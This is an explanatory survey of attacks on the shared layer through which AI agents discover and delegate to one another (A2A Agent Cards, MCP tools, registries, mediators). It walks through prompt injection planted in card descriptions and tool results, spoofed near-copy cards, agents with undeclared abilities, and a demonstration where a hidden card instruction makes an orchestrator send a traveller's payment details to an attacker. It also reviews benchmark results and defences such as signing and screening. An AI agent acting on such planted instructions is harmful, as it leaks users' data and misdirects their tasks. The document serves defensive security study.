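# Attacks on the shared infrastructure that coordinates AI agents

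## How AI agents find, choose and instruct one another

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and other agents. One company can build a few agents and connect them by hand, but agents from different makers need a shared coordination layer. This layer consists of published descriptions of what each agent does, catalogues of those descriptions, a common message format, and sometimes a party that recommends actions to each agent. Agents act on what they read in this layer, so an attacker who tampers with it can misdirect an agent even when the agent is working as designed and pursuing its user's goals.

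AI agents use two open protocols for much of their communication. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to let agents discover one another and delegate work. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends using both, MCP for tools and A2A for agents. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026, and the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026.

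Kong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*, use the example of planning a trip to illustrate the purpose of agent communication. Today a traveller visits one website after another. With communicating agents, the traveller hands the whole job to a single agent, which deals directly with the agents of the hotel and the train company. Booking the hotel alone involves most of the coordination layer.

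### One hotel booking, from request to result

A traveller asks for a room in Lisbon for three nights, under 150 euros a night. The request goes to an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task and delegates the parts to other agents. Its model acts on whatever text it is given, called its context window. At the start, the window holds a system prompt from the orchestrator's developer, the traveller's request, and usually a list of available tools. The developer and the traveller are the people the agent is supposed to obey, and so far they have written most of the text in the window.

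The orchestrator now needs a hotel agent. The IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft circulated at the internet's main standards body, uses "agent discovery" to mean finding another agent or tool and learning enough about it to interact. Discovery can happen before or during a task. Under A2A, the orchestrator needs to find an Agent Card, a file listing an agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists three ways to get one. A developer can configure the card in advance. If the orchestrator already knows the hotel company's web domain, it can fetch the card from a fixed path there. The orchestrator can also query a registry, a shared catalogue of agents, tools or skills.

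A registry suits an orchestrator that has no particular hotel company in mind. According to the A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A*, operators submit their agents' cards, the orchestrator searches by skill, tag or provider, and the registry returns the matching cards. The protocol does not specify how cards get into a registry, so the amount of checking depends on who runs it. A company's internal registry may admit only agents that its staff have reviewed. The community-run A2A Registry works on the principle "We trust the agent card" and lets anyone whose agent publishes a valid card at the standard path add it with one request. This confirms that the card exists and has the right format, but not that the agent can book a hotel room.

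(Some registries list skills in a different sense. There a skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to do a kind of task. In an Agent Card, a skill is only an ability that the agent advertises.)

Suppose the registry returns five cards. The orchestrator's software typically puts them into the context window, and the model compares them. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the protocol's data fields, defines the card as a "self-describing manifest". The agent's operator writes the agent's name, the name of the organisation behind it, a free-text account of its purpose, and for each skill a description, keywords and optional example prompts. A2A attaches no fixed meaning to these skills, as the second part of Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) points out, so a model or routing rules written by the developer must match the task to an agent.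 The choice of hotel agent therefore rests largely on what the five operators say about their own agents. While the model judges each card, the text of the others is also in its context window, including the text of cards it goes on to reject.

Under the protocol, the orchestrator should validate the server's TLS certificate, the credential a website uses to prove its domain name. The publisher can also choose to sign the card cryptographically, and the A2A Project advises clients to verify at least one signature before trusting a card. Neither check tests whether the card's description is accurate.

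After picking an agent, the orchestrator sends a message to the address on that agent's card. The orchestrator's model writes the message, which describes what the traveller wants. Identity checks now run in the other direction, and the hotel agent's server must authenticate each request against the login requirements on its card. According to Red Hat (2025), the credentials travel in the header of the web request, and the messages themselves do not carry the agents' primary identity. Even if the server has verified the sender, its model receives only the text of the message unless a developer adds the sender's verified name to the context.

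A2A uses the role "user" to mark every message from the requesting side, although another program may have written it. If the hotel agent's developer copies that role straight into the model's context, the model may treat text from an unknown orchestrator as a request from a person the agent serves.

The hotel agent can answer at once or open a task, which moves through a series of recorded states. If the traveller forgot to give dates, the hotel agent marks the task as needing more input, and its question enters the orchestrator's context. The hotel agent can also pause a task to request authorisation, such as a login or a person's approval before payment. If the orchestrator is working for another agent, it can pass that request on to that agent. Anything the hotel agent writes during the task, including a status update, is text from an outside party that may reach the orchestrator's model.

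### What happens inside the hotel's agent

A2A lets the orchestrator see the remote agent's card, the task and its states, but not the agent's tools, memory or plans. The hotel agent will probably find a room using one or more MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents over MCP.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes how an agent finds and calls a tool. Software on the agent's side, called the client, requests a list of tools from the server. The server returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The model selects a tool from the list, such as one that searches for rooms, and the client sends the call to the server. The server runs the tool and returns a result, which the client passes to the model. The server can notify clients if the list later changes.

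The hotel agent's model reads both tool descriptions and tool results from the tool provider. Whoever wrote the server wrote the descriptions, but the results may include text from almost anyone, since a room search can return listings by hotel owners and reviews by guests. The protocol also recommends passing errors from a tool's execution to the model so that it can correct itself and try again, so these messages are meant to change what the model does next.

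MCP leaves most of the checking to the client and its users. Clients must treat a tool's annotations, the optional properties that describe its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A person should always be able to refuse a tool call. The safety principles in Model Context Protocol (2025) go further and require explicit user consent before any tool runs. For tool results, the official blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) says that anything a tool treats as external should be considered a possible source of untrusted content.

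These rules fit a person using an assistant at a computer better than they fit the booking. The tool call takes place inside the hotel company's system, so a confirmation box would appear to the company's staff, if to anyone. The traveller would learn of it only if the hotel agent passed the question back.

The hotel agent finally returns a hotel name, a price and a booking reference as an artifact, A2A's term for the output of a task. The orchestrator's model reads it and tells the traveller that the room is booked. No step requires anyone to confirm the reservation separately with the hotel. In a notice attached to its sample code, the A2A Project warns developers to treat cards, messages, artifacts and task statuses from external agents as untrusted input.

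### Why text can act as an instruction

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a language model treats as an instruction. In the booking, an attacker could place such text in a card description, a guest review or an error message, among other places. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes how software inserts the card directly into the model's context without a strict boundary, and the model treats a description as a command.

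Ordinary software has a good defence against the equivalent problem. A program that queries a database can send the command and a customer's name through separate channels, so the database never executes the name, whatever characters it contains. A language model has no separate channel for data, so its software joins the system prompt, the request, the cards and the tool results into one sequence, and the model produces its next words from all of it. LevelBlue, a security company, says the root cause of prompt injection is that the model cannot easily separate trusted from untrusted input.

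Developers can mark the untrusted part of the input and tell the model to treat it only as data. They can also train models to give the system prompt priority over text that arrives from tools. Both measures help, but the markers and the warning are in the same sequence as everything else the model reads, and no separate mechanism enforces them. Training only makes the model likely to follow them, and an attacker can try many wordings to look for one that works.

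Even with better markers, an agent would have to let outside text influence it, since a card that could not affect the choice of hotel agent would be useless. Much legitimate text also looks like an instruction. The A2A specification's sample card, for a route-planning agent, includes example requests phrased as commands. A real hotel might state that guests must confirm their arrival time before paying, and a good agent should act on that. To tell this sentence from a malicious one, the agent has to judge what the traveller wants and what a hotel may reasonably ask for, because grammar does not distinguish the two sentences.

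An attacker does not always need to inject an instruction. If an agent's card falsely advertises the lowest prices in Lisbon, a model that treats the card strictly as data can still rely on the false claim and choose the wrong agent.

### What a mediator adds

The orchestrator in the booking works for one traveller, but agents that serve different people often have to coordinate their actions without anyone in command. Suppose a conference brings 400 travellers, each with an agent, to a town with two hotels. If every agent tries the cheaper hotel, most requests fail and the agents all rush to the other one. A mediator, a trusted party or device that recommends an action to each agent so that their actions fit together, can prevent this. It collects the requests, compares them with the rooms available, and recommends one hotel to some agents and the other to the rest.

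The idea of a mediator comes from game theory, and a traffic light is a familiar example. Drivers at a junction follow their own signal instead of negotiating, and expect drivers on the other road to follow theirs. The light works because drivers rely on it, even though it can't force them to stop. Whether an agent benefits from relying on a mediator depends on the payoffs and on what the other agents do.

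This arrangement requires an unusual kind of trust. An agent can compare a hotel's price with other prices, but it often cannot judge a recommendation that way, because the recommendation makes sense only as part of a plan and the agent may see only its own part. "Take the more expensive hotel" is sensible advice only if the mediator has sent 200 others to the cheaper one. The A2A specification lists clients and servers among its core concepts but no mediator, so a mediator's recommendation sent over A2A would probably arrive as an ordinary message from another agent.

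### Who the attacker is, and what can go wrong

The threat model here, which states what an attacker can and cannot do, assumes that the agents are honest. Each tries to serve its user and follow the agreed protocol, even if an attacker has misled it. The attacker controls part of what the agents share, from a single Agent Card, MCP server or review in a search result to a whole registry or mediator. The attacker does not control the honest agents' models or their users' requests. The threat model excludes agents that pursue hidden goals or collude against their users, which call for different remedies.

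An honest orchestrator can still spread harm if it has been misled. It will pass a false price or a planted instruction to the next agent, which has good reason to trust it.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists 193 threats in nine categories, including identity and provenance, injection, and trust exploitation. A generative model proposed the threats and an expert reviewed them, so the count reflects how many failures are conceivable and gives little idea of how often each occurs. For judging defences, it is more useful to ask exactly what false information caused an honest agent to act wrongly.

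Sometimes a card gives a false identity. For example, it may name a well-known hotel chain as its provider but give the address of the attacker's server. Anyone can type any name as the provider. Certificates and signatures guard against this, provided that the orchestrator checks them and already knows which domain or signing key belongs to the real chain.

A correctly identified party can also make a false claim. For example, a genuine booking company with a valid certificate and a properly signed card could advertise refunds it never pays or access to hotels with which it has no contract. Every identity check would succeed because the company is who it says it is. Ghumare notes that signing protects the integrity of the card but leaves open whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key. Evidence for that decision has to come from elsewhere, such as test bookings, past results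 or a reviewer with no stake in the sale.

The hardest case for the orchestrator is a genuine component that an attacker has taken over. The hotel chain's own server begins to return whatever the intruder wants, while its valid certificate and years of good service still make it look trustworthy. A stolen signing key has a similar effect, because the attacker's cards pass verification until clients learn that the owner has revoked the key. Prompt injection can temporarily have the same effect without a break-in. A planted review steers the hotel agent's model while the agent's code remains intact, and the orchestrator cannot easily distinguish this from a takeover.

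The reach of an attack depends on which component the attacker controls. An attacker who controls a hotel agent can cheat the travellers who book through it. One who controls a registry can choose which hotel agents thousands of orchestrators see, and one who controls a mediator can send all 400 conference guests to the same full hotel. Registries, mediators, orchestrators and shared message boards can all be hubs, which are single components that many agents rely on.

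## Agent descriptions that misstate identity or ability

An attacker who wants to interfere with the Lisbon booking can start by publishing a single Agent Card, without breaking into any system. The card can mislead in four ways. A booking company can advertise access to every hotel in Lisbon when it has contracts with only six. An impostor can copy a well-known chain's card and change a detail or two. A company can publish an otherwise accurate card for a working booking agent but leave out that the agent keeps copies of guests' passport numbers. Or an operator can use the description field to give an instruction to the model that reads it.

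Detecting each of these takes different evidence. A test booking would reveal that an agent exaggerates its ability, but not that it copies passport numbers. Proof of who owns the web address would expose only the impostor. An instruction on the card can do harm even if every factual statement there is true and nobody hires the agent. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) divides these attacks more finely, into ten kinds of manipulation, some aimed at automated card checkers.

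### Exaggerated ability

A card can overstate an agent's ability even when nobody means to deceive. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) gives the example of a planning agent that reviews a contract and has an agent from a registry summarize the clauses on who must compensate whom. The registry agent, which runs on a small, cheap model, returns a well-written summary that mixes up the parties. No error message or delay warns the planner, which puts the summary into the final document. The registry agent's operator may have believed the card was accurate.

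An A2A card has no standard field for how often the agent is right, on what kinds of input, or what evidence supports this. Mittal defines an agent's true reliability *r* as the probability that its result is correct, and its advertised capability *a* as whether its card lists the skill. The orchestrator receives only *a*, so careful and careless operators can publish identical cards.

The errors also compound when agents work in a chain. If three agents are each right 85% of the time, their failures are independent, and the final answer needs all three to be right, the answer is correct about 61% of the time. Agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same inputs, so the chain is right somewhat more often than that, but a second opinion from another agent is less useful.

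Mittal expects honest operators to lose out, for the reason the economist George Akerlof gave in 1970 about used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars then stop selling, which lowers both the average quality and the price buyers offer. Similarly, an operator who pays for a better model and careful testing earns no more trust than one who pays for neither, and so has little reason to keep paying for them.

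Mittal's argument is strongest for one-off work that the orchestrator cannot check. A client may not discover a mistake in a legal summary for years. But a traveller soon discovers that a hotel has no record of the booking, and an orchestrator that keeps a record of such failures can stop using the agent. The argument is theoretical, and the paper has no new measurements of how operators behave.

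LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, written when A2A was brand new, was an early public warning about deliberate exaggeration in agent cards. A consultant at SpiderLabs, the company's security research team, set up an orchestrator and four dummy agents on one computer. Three had cards that modestly described their jobs, which were repeating text, reporting the weather and converting currency. The fourth, a rogue agent, had a card containing a claim that it did everything well and an instruction always to choose it. When the consultant asked for the value of one pound in dollars, the orchestrator's model wrote in its reasoning that the currency converter was the direct match, but it chose the rogue agent for its versatility and supposed priority.

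The consultant imagined an attacker who has already broken into one minor agent and rewrites its card to attract work meant for the others. The attacker would then see the data in each task and could return false answers, such as a slightly wrong exchange rate. The demonstration made the danger plausible, but it consisted of one question with canned replies. The card also combined a boast with an instruction, and both appear in the model's reasoning, so the test cannot show whether the boast would have worked alone.

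*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market, not built on A2A, in which customers' agents read businesses' descriptions of themselves and pay for a restaurant meal or a contractor's services. The experimenters compared an honest description with separate versions containing fake credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, or injected instructions, and counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulating business.

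GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted the tactics, with average payments typically below one. Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of them, while the stronger of two injected instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to manipulate. Injected instructions often redirected all of their payments, and fake credentials and invented popularity also worked on the two open models.

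Boasting alone seems to be a weak attack on a good model, and the models tested are already more than a year old. But the claims in the experiment were conspicuous. A false promise of free cancellation would look like any other hotel's terms, so even a good model could accept it. Reply speed mattered more than any description in the experiment. Models chose the first offer to arrive 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third.

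### Near-copies of another agent's card

Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* compares an Agent Card to a business card, on which anyone can print that they are a doctor. If the genuine card is public, an impostor can copy it. The false identity can also be that of a model. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a benchmark of 1,890 tasks, assumes an attacker who can change the label stating which model runs a subagent without changing the model itself.

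*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, measured how often models pick a near-copy. The researchers built their test system from the A2A Project's official samples and adapted it to travel, healthcare and finance by changing its prompts, tools and cards. A front end passes each user's request to a host agent, which acts as the orchestrator and reaches three remote agents over A2A. All four agents run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each domain has 100 harmless tasks and 100 tasks for each of five attacks, for a total of 1,800 across the three domains. A sixth attack reuses the harmless tasks.

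In an attack called AgentCard Spoofing, the attacker adds altered copies of a genuine agent card to the registry. To test it, the experimenters had a language model write a plausible card, which served as the genuine one, and then produce copies that each had one small change. They showed a model the genuine card and ten copies and asked it to answer with the number of one card. Any answer other than the genuine card's number counted as a success for the attacker.

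Spoofing succeeded in 82.0% of trials in travel, 81.6% in healthcare and 82.8% in finance. These are averages over several models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4. Grok 4 did best but still chose some fakes. The attack succeeded 98% of the time in a version of the test for the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), another system in which agents publish descriptions of themselves.

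### What the 82% figure measures

A model that chooses at random among *k* fake cards and one genuine card picks a fake with probability *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 91% for ten fakes. The models in the main test found the genuine card in about 18% of trials, twice the rate expected by chance. The printed prompt refers to ten cards instead of eleven, but a random choice among ten cards would still fail 90% of the time.

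The basic prompt instructed the model to find a card that could do the task, but didn't specify that the card had to be genuine. Nearly all the copies advertised the same abilities as the original, so a model could follow the instruction perfectly and still fail the trial by choosing a copy.

Li and colleagues also wrote a stricter prompt, which warns about near-duplicates and lists checks on signatures, certificates and web addresses. But a model cannot validate a certificate by reading a card. The template for the generated cards also has an unencrypted web address and no signature, so a model that applied the checks strictly would have to reject the genuine card too, which is a success for the attacker under the benchmark's definition.

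Many of the fakes would not have diverted a task even if an orchestrator had picked them. Of the nine kinds of alteration the appendix describes, only one changes the host in the card's web address. The others change details such as a version number, a setting or one character in a name. The orchestrator would still contact the genuine agent's address in those cases, although a wrong setting might make the request fail. If the fakes were spread evenly over the nine kinds, a random choice would send the task to an attacker's address about one time in ten.

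In an appendix, the experimenters varied the number of fakes and concluded that a modest increase makes discovery fail almost every time. Much of that increase is arithmetic, as a comparison with blind choice shows:

| Number of fakes | Attack success rate reported by Li and colleagues | Rate for a blind choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 87.5% |
| 10 (appendix) | 99% | 91% |
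| 10 (main test, average over models) | about 82% | 91% |

With three fakes, the result is almost exactly what random choice would produce. With seven and ten, the attacker did better than that. If the 99% figure comes from 100 trials, the number of spoofing tasks in each domain, random choice would produce a result that high less than once in a thousand runs. Something may have made the model more likely to pick the fakes, such as a tendency to choose the highest version number, which belonged to an altered copy. But in the main test, which also used ten fakes, the attacker did worse than random choice would. The two tests may have used different models, and neither figure reliably measures how persuasive a fake card is.

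A card's text cannot prove identity, because a spoofed card can copy a genuine one word for word. The orchestrator therefore has to know the real chain's domain or signing key beforehand.

Near-copies of an agent's card are still a threat because they don't have to be persuasive. An impostor who gets ten cards with false addresses into a registry will receive most of the tasks from any orchestrator that cannot tell the cards apart. Publishing ten cards is easy, so the threat depends largely on whether the registry accepts near-duplicates.

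To measure persuasion, experimenters need to change a card's wording and keep everything else the same. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) does this with 106 requests for plane tickets. The experimenters duplicated a ticketing agent's card and varied one feature at a time, such as the length of the name or the tone of the description. They counted a success when the model chose the duplicate's address, which would have sent the task to the wrong place.

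### Hidden abilities behind a benign card

Li and colleagues call it Capability Cloaking when an agent has at least one ability that its card does not declare. The card may be authentic, and the agent may have every skill listed on it. An orchestrator cannot detect the omission by examining the card, and A2A does not let it inspect the agent's tools or memory.

The experimenters placed one cloaked agent among honest agents and ran the harmless tasks. They counted the attack as successful if the system did not detect the cloaked agent, and it succeeded in every trial in all three domains. With the cloaked agent present, the score on these tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare, and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance.

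For safety, the agent used in these tests was prompted to invent everything, inflate all numbers by a factor of at least 100, and attach a notice that the data was fabricated, so it was far from stealthy. A host that accepts such output is not checking results at all, which is a serious weakness in sample code that developers may copy. But the perfect success rate is weak evidence of how well a more careful system would detect a subtle deception.

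The fall in scores, which ranged from 20% to 32%, needs a similar qualification. If the cloaked agent replaced one of the three remote agents and the work was evenly divided, its useless answers would be expected to lower the score by about a third. The measured losses show the damage from an agent that does its job badly, whereas the definition describes an agent with an extra ability.

The passport-copying hotel agent, by contrast, would make every booking correctly, because good service brings it more data, so its scores on harmless tasks would not change. Detecting the copying would require monitoring what the agent does with the data, which is usually possible only within the hotel company's own systems. An orchestrator can at least limit the loss by sending only the data the booking needs.

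### The other four attacks and a guardrail

The remaining four attacks in A2ASecBench exploit task handling and do not depend on a misleading card. Half-Open Task Flooding creates many tasks that wait for more input and take up capacity. Cycle Overflow gets agents to send work back and forth without finishing it. In Agent-Side Request Forgery, a requester gets a remote agent to fetch something from an internal address the requester could not reach directly. Artifact-Triggered Script Injection hides code in an agent's output so that it runs in the user's browser. All four succeeded in every trial in all three domains.

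Li and colleagues repeated these four attacks with NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for filtering what goes into and comes out of a language-model system. The attack success rates with the guardrail in place were:

| Attack | Travel | Healthcare | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Open Task Flooding | 91% | 85% | 90% |
| Cycle Overflow | 66% | 73% | 70% |
| Agent-Side Request Forgery | 37% | 23% | 48% |
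| Artifact-Triggered Script Injection | 94% | 93% | 91% |

The guardrail did best against request forgery, because an internal address in a request is an obvious warning sign. In flooding, the harm comes from the number of requests, and each one can be as ordinary as a request for a cheap hotel without dates. A filter that judges requests one at a time therefore has little basis for blocking them.

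These results do not show whether a guardrail would stop a misleading card. The experimenters did not include spoofing or cloaking in this test. They also placed the guardrail between the user and the front end, but Agent Cards enter the system later, when the host looks for an agent.

### Instructions placed inside a card

Advertising and instruction can be hard to tell apart. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found a public card for a cryptocurrency-analysis agent that lists the agent's merits and says it should be the top recommendation for such tools. A human reader would dismiss this as marketing, but a model choosing an agent might treat it as guidance on how to choose.

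An instruction in an agent's description can also affect more than which agent is chosen. In the talk *One Agent to Rule Them All*, Cohen warned early on that developers create a backdoor when they put an outside agent's card text into the delegating agent's instructions. The abstract describes attacks that steal sensitive data, disrupt the service, send phishing messages and spread to other parts of the system while the user sees nothing unusual, but it gives no success rates. The security company Zenity lists the talk on its *Black Hat SecTor* page, among its sessions at the Toronto conference.

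Keysight demonstrated one such theft in March 2026, using a hotel booking. The orchestrator had collected its remote agents' cards before any user arrived, and one card's description contained a hidden instruction. A user then asked for a room and supplied a name, travel dates and payment card details. The orchestrator's software put the request, all the stored agent cards and a list of available tools into one prompt and asked the model to plan the booking.

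The first step in the model's plan was to send the complete booking data to an outside address given in the card's text. The second was to delegate the booking to the hotel agent as usual. The orchestrator carried out both steps because each used a tool the model was allowed to call. The user could still get a room and would have had no obvious reason to suspect that a stranger now had the payment details.

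The orchestrator's own tool sent the data before the hotel agent had received anything, so this attack differs from one in which an agent wins the task by exaggerating its abilities. Since the prompt contained every stored card, a card could in principle cause the same leak even if the model never chose its agent. Checking only the chosen agent would then be too late to prevent the leak.

The theft also depended on the orchestrator having a tool that could send data to any web address, although a booking requires it to contact only the agent it has chosen. Removing that tool alone might not have prevented the theft, because the orchestrator could also fetch web pages and run Python code, which can offer other ways to send data out. A list of approved addresses would be a firmer safeguard if it were enforced outside the model on everything the orchestrator sends, including traffic from code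 it runs. The instruction could still have disrupted the orchestrator's plan, but the list would have blocked a direct transfer to the attacker's address. Tool descriptions can also carry instructions, and the damage from those likewise depends on what else the agent has permission to do.

Keysight has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells network-testing products and its post promotes a simulation of this attack in one of them. However, the sequence it describes is consistent with how orchestrators handle cards. The post's working example shows that a card can cause such a leak, but the post gives no success rate across models or systems.

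## What signing and screening agent descriptions can establish

An orchestrator can verify an Agent Card's cryptographic signature and screen its wording before passing the text to its model. The signature can tie the card to its issuer and reveal any later change, while screening looks for attempts to manipulate the model. A card may pass both checks even if the agent does not do what the card describes.

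### How a card signature works

A2A has had a field for signatures since version 0.3, and version 1.0 settled how to produce and check them, according to Ghumare. Signing uses a pair of matching keys. The Lisbon hotel chain keeps its private key secret and publishes its public key. Only the private key can produce the chain's signature, but anyone with the public key can check it.

Under the A2A Project's specification, the chain's software first rewrites the card in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no extra spaces. A signature covers exact characters, and two copies of the same card can differ in layout. The software leaves out the signature field, since a signature cannot cover itself. It then writes a short header that names the signing algorithm and the key, and sometimes gives a web address for the public key. Finally, it computes the signature from the header and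 the card together and attaches it to the card.

To check the card, the orchestrator obtains the public key, converts the card it received to the same standard form and tests the signature against the result. The test fails if anyone has changed the agent's address, a skill or one letter of the description since the chain signed the card.

A TLS certificate alone cannot verify an agent's card, because it authenticates only a connection. When an orchestrator gets the hotel chain's card from a registry, the certificate confirms that the orchestrator has reached the registry, but not that the registry passed on the card unaltered. According to *card signing*, a documentation page for the agent-building framework AG2, a signature travels with the card and remains valid after the card has been cached or passed through a registry. An intruder in the registry could still withhold the chain's card,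 but could not rewrite it without invalidating the signature.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves only that the holder of a certain private key signed this exact card, so the orchestrator still has to identify which key belongs to the chain. The specification lets clients fetch the public key from the address in the header or keep their own store of trusted keys. An address supplied with the card is not enough by itself, because an impostor can publish a key too. The orchestrator needs a source that it already associates with the chain, such as the chain's web domain or a list compiled by the developer.

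The Linux Foundation's *A2A protocol surpasses 150 organizations* describes signed cards as a feature for "cryptographic identity verification". That is fair if the client already knows the provider's key. But when an orchestrator finds an unfamiliar booking agent through a registry, the signature mainly helps it recognise the same key holder next time.

Signing also remains optional. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which cites the specification as it stood on 2 November, calls the assurance from signing a baseline that applies only where agents choose to sign. The official Python and JavaScript software kits include functions for checking signatures, but a developer has to connect them. If an orchestrator treats unsigned cards like signed ones, signing gives it little protection from impostors, who can leave their cards unsigned. Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol*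 (2025) predicted that spoofed cards would become part of the internet's constant low-effort abuse, since they are easy to make and A2A has no central registry.

Inside a single company's systems, the platform operator can also check which program is serving a card. In Red Hat's method for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines, the platform gives each running program a cryptographic identity. The program signs the card with its key, and the platform checks that that program is allowed to serve it. A look-alike program running under another account fails the check. But an attacker who has broken into the company's build system could put an altered card into the genuine program, and the check would still pass. Red Hat is exploring a second signature, made when the software is built, to show that an approved process produced the card.

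The validity of these signatures doesn't depend on what the text means, so a card with a false promise or a hidden instruction can have a valid signature. The signature may still help later, since a traveller's lawyer could use it to show that a company made a promise it did not keep.

*OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for shared agent infrastructure, keeps separate records of who controls an agent's identifier, what description is on its card, what the registrar declared, and what the central platform verified and published. A client can then see which of these facts someone has checked, instead of relying on a single "verified" badge.

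### A survey of public Agent Cards

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built SECCARD, a system that screens the meaning of an Agent Card's text, which signatures do not check. To learn what real cards look like, they first probed 36.1 million domains from a March 2026 web index and found 310 valid cards, about one per 116,000 domains.

Two annotators independently labelled each of the 310 cards benign, suspicious or malicious, and agreed on 300. This figure overstates how reliable the labels are, because nearly all the cards are benign and two people assigning labels at random in the same proportions would agree about 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.804 on a scale where 1 is perfect. All ten disagreements were over whether a card was benign or suspicious. Of the 32 cards that at least one annotator called suspicious, only 22 were called suspicious by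 both, so even people who have studied the matter have trouble telling strong marketing from manipulation.

After discussing the ten, the annotators agreed that 282 cards were benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious. The malicious card, from the cryptocurrency-analysis agent, contains an attempt to bias recommendations in that agent's favour. The published excerpt contains no attempt to steal data or take over an orchestrator, and the label does not mean that the agent itself does anything harmful.

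These 310 cards are a small and particular sample. Companies also keep cards on internal systems, where a public probe cannot find them. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, searched a more promising set of 22,341 web hosts connected with companies that offer programming interfaces. Only 65 providers had a card, and just ten of the cards passed every check of their structure. Ten may be an undercount, because Lane marked cards down for using the field "supportedInterfaces", which is the correct name in version 1.0. But fifteen of the 65 providers had their card at an address that the protocol has since abandoned, where an up-to-date client would not look. Public discovery through A2A was still rare in mid-2026, and much of it did not work properly.

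### How SECCARD screens a card

SECCARD checks a card before the orchestrator uses it to choose an agent. The timing matters because a card can cause a leak even if the orchestrator never chooses the agent it describes, as Keysight's hotel demonstration showed.

The system first checks that the card has the fields A2A requires, which removes error pages and other files that are not cards. It then uses fixed rules to look for features of the text and its structure that often accompany manipulation. The same card always gets the same result from these rules, and because they involve no language model, they cannot be made to follow instructions in the card.

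Fixed rules cannot determine whether a claim makes sense in context, so SECCARD also has a language model label the card benign, suspicious or malicious. The model has no tools and no memory of other conversations, so a card that manipulates it can cause a wrong label but cannot make it send data or hire anyone.

SECCARD leaves each operator to decide how to combine the rules with the judge's verdict and what to do with a flagged card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues report detection rates for the judge alone. A system that combined the layers might catch more bad cards but also raise more false alarms.

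### How well the judges did

The experimenters tested nine language models as judges on three sets of cards. The first was the 310 public cards. For the second, they took 60 of the benign public cards and made ten altered versions of each, one for every kind of manipulation in their classification. This gave them 600 manipulated cards, and they kept the 60 originals as controls. The third was 260 manipulated cards that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from scratch.

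In the table, recall is the share of bad cards that the judge flagged. The false-positive rate is the share of benign cards that it flagged, and precision is the share of flagged cards that were bad. For the public cards, "bad" means that the annotators labelled the card suspicious or malicious.

| Judge | Recall, altered cards | Recall, synthetic cards | Recall, public cards | False-positive rate, public cards | Precision, public cards |
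|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 92.3% | 89.3% | 5.0% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.3% | 86.5% | 100.0% | 28.4% | 25.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 96.4% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 81.9% | 100.0% | 45.7% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86.3% | 73.8% | 85.7% | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 70.8% | 82.1% | 0.7% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.2% | 63.5% | 96.4% | 44.0% | 17.9% |
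| Phi-4 | 56.8% | 42.7% | 100.0% | 46.5% | 17.6% |
| Mistral Nemo | 33.7% | 25.8% | 96.4% | 14.9% | 39.1% |

Recall on the synthetic cards ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% across judges given the same prompt. A judge can get high recall by flagging indiscriminately. Phi-4 caught all 28 bad public cards, but it also flagged almost half of the benign ones.

GPT-5.5 has the best overall record. On the public cards, it caught 25 of the 28 bad ones and flagged 14 of the 282 benign ones. Its accuracy was 94.5%, but a screener that approved every card would have scored 91.0%, so accuracy is a poor measure here.

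GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 controls, a false-positive rate of 1.7%. With so few controls, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 9%.

The lower figure is also suspect because all nine judges had a lower false-positive rate on the 60 controls than on the full set of public cards that the annotators had judged benign. The controls came from that set, so the rates should have been similar. Chance could easily explain the difference for GPT-5.5, but not for some of the others. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged about 26% of the benign public cards, so it should have flagged around 16 of a random 60, but it flagged 3. Perhaps the 60 were unusually clean, or some setting changed between the two tests. Either way, 5.0% is probably a better guide than 1.7% to how GPT-5.5 would treat public cards.

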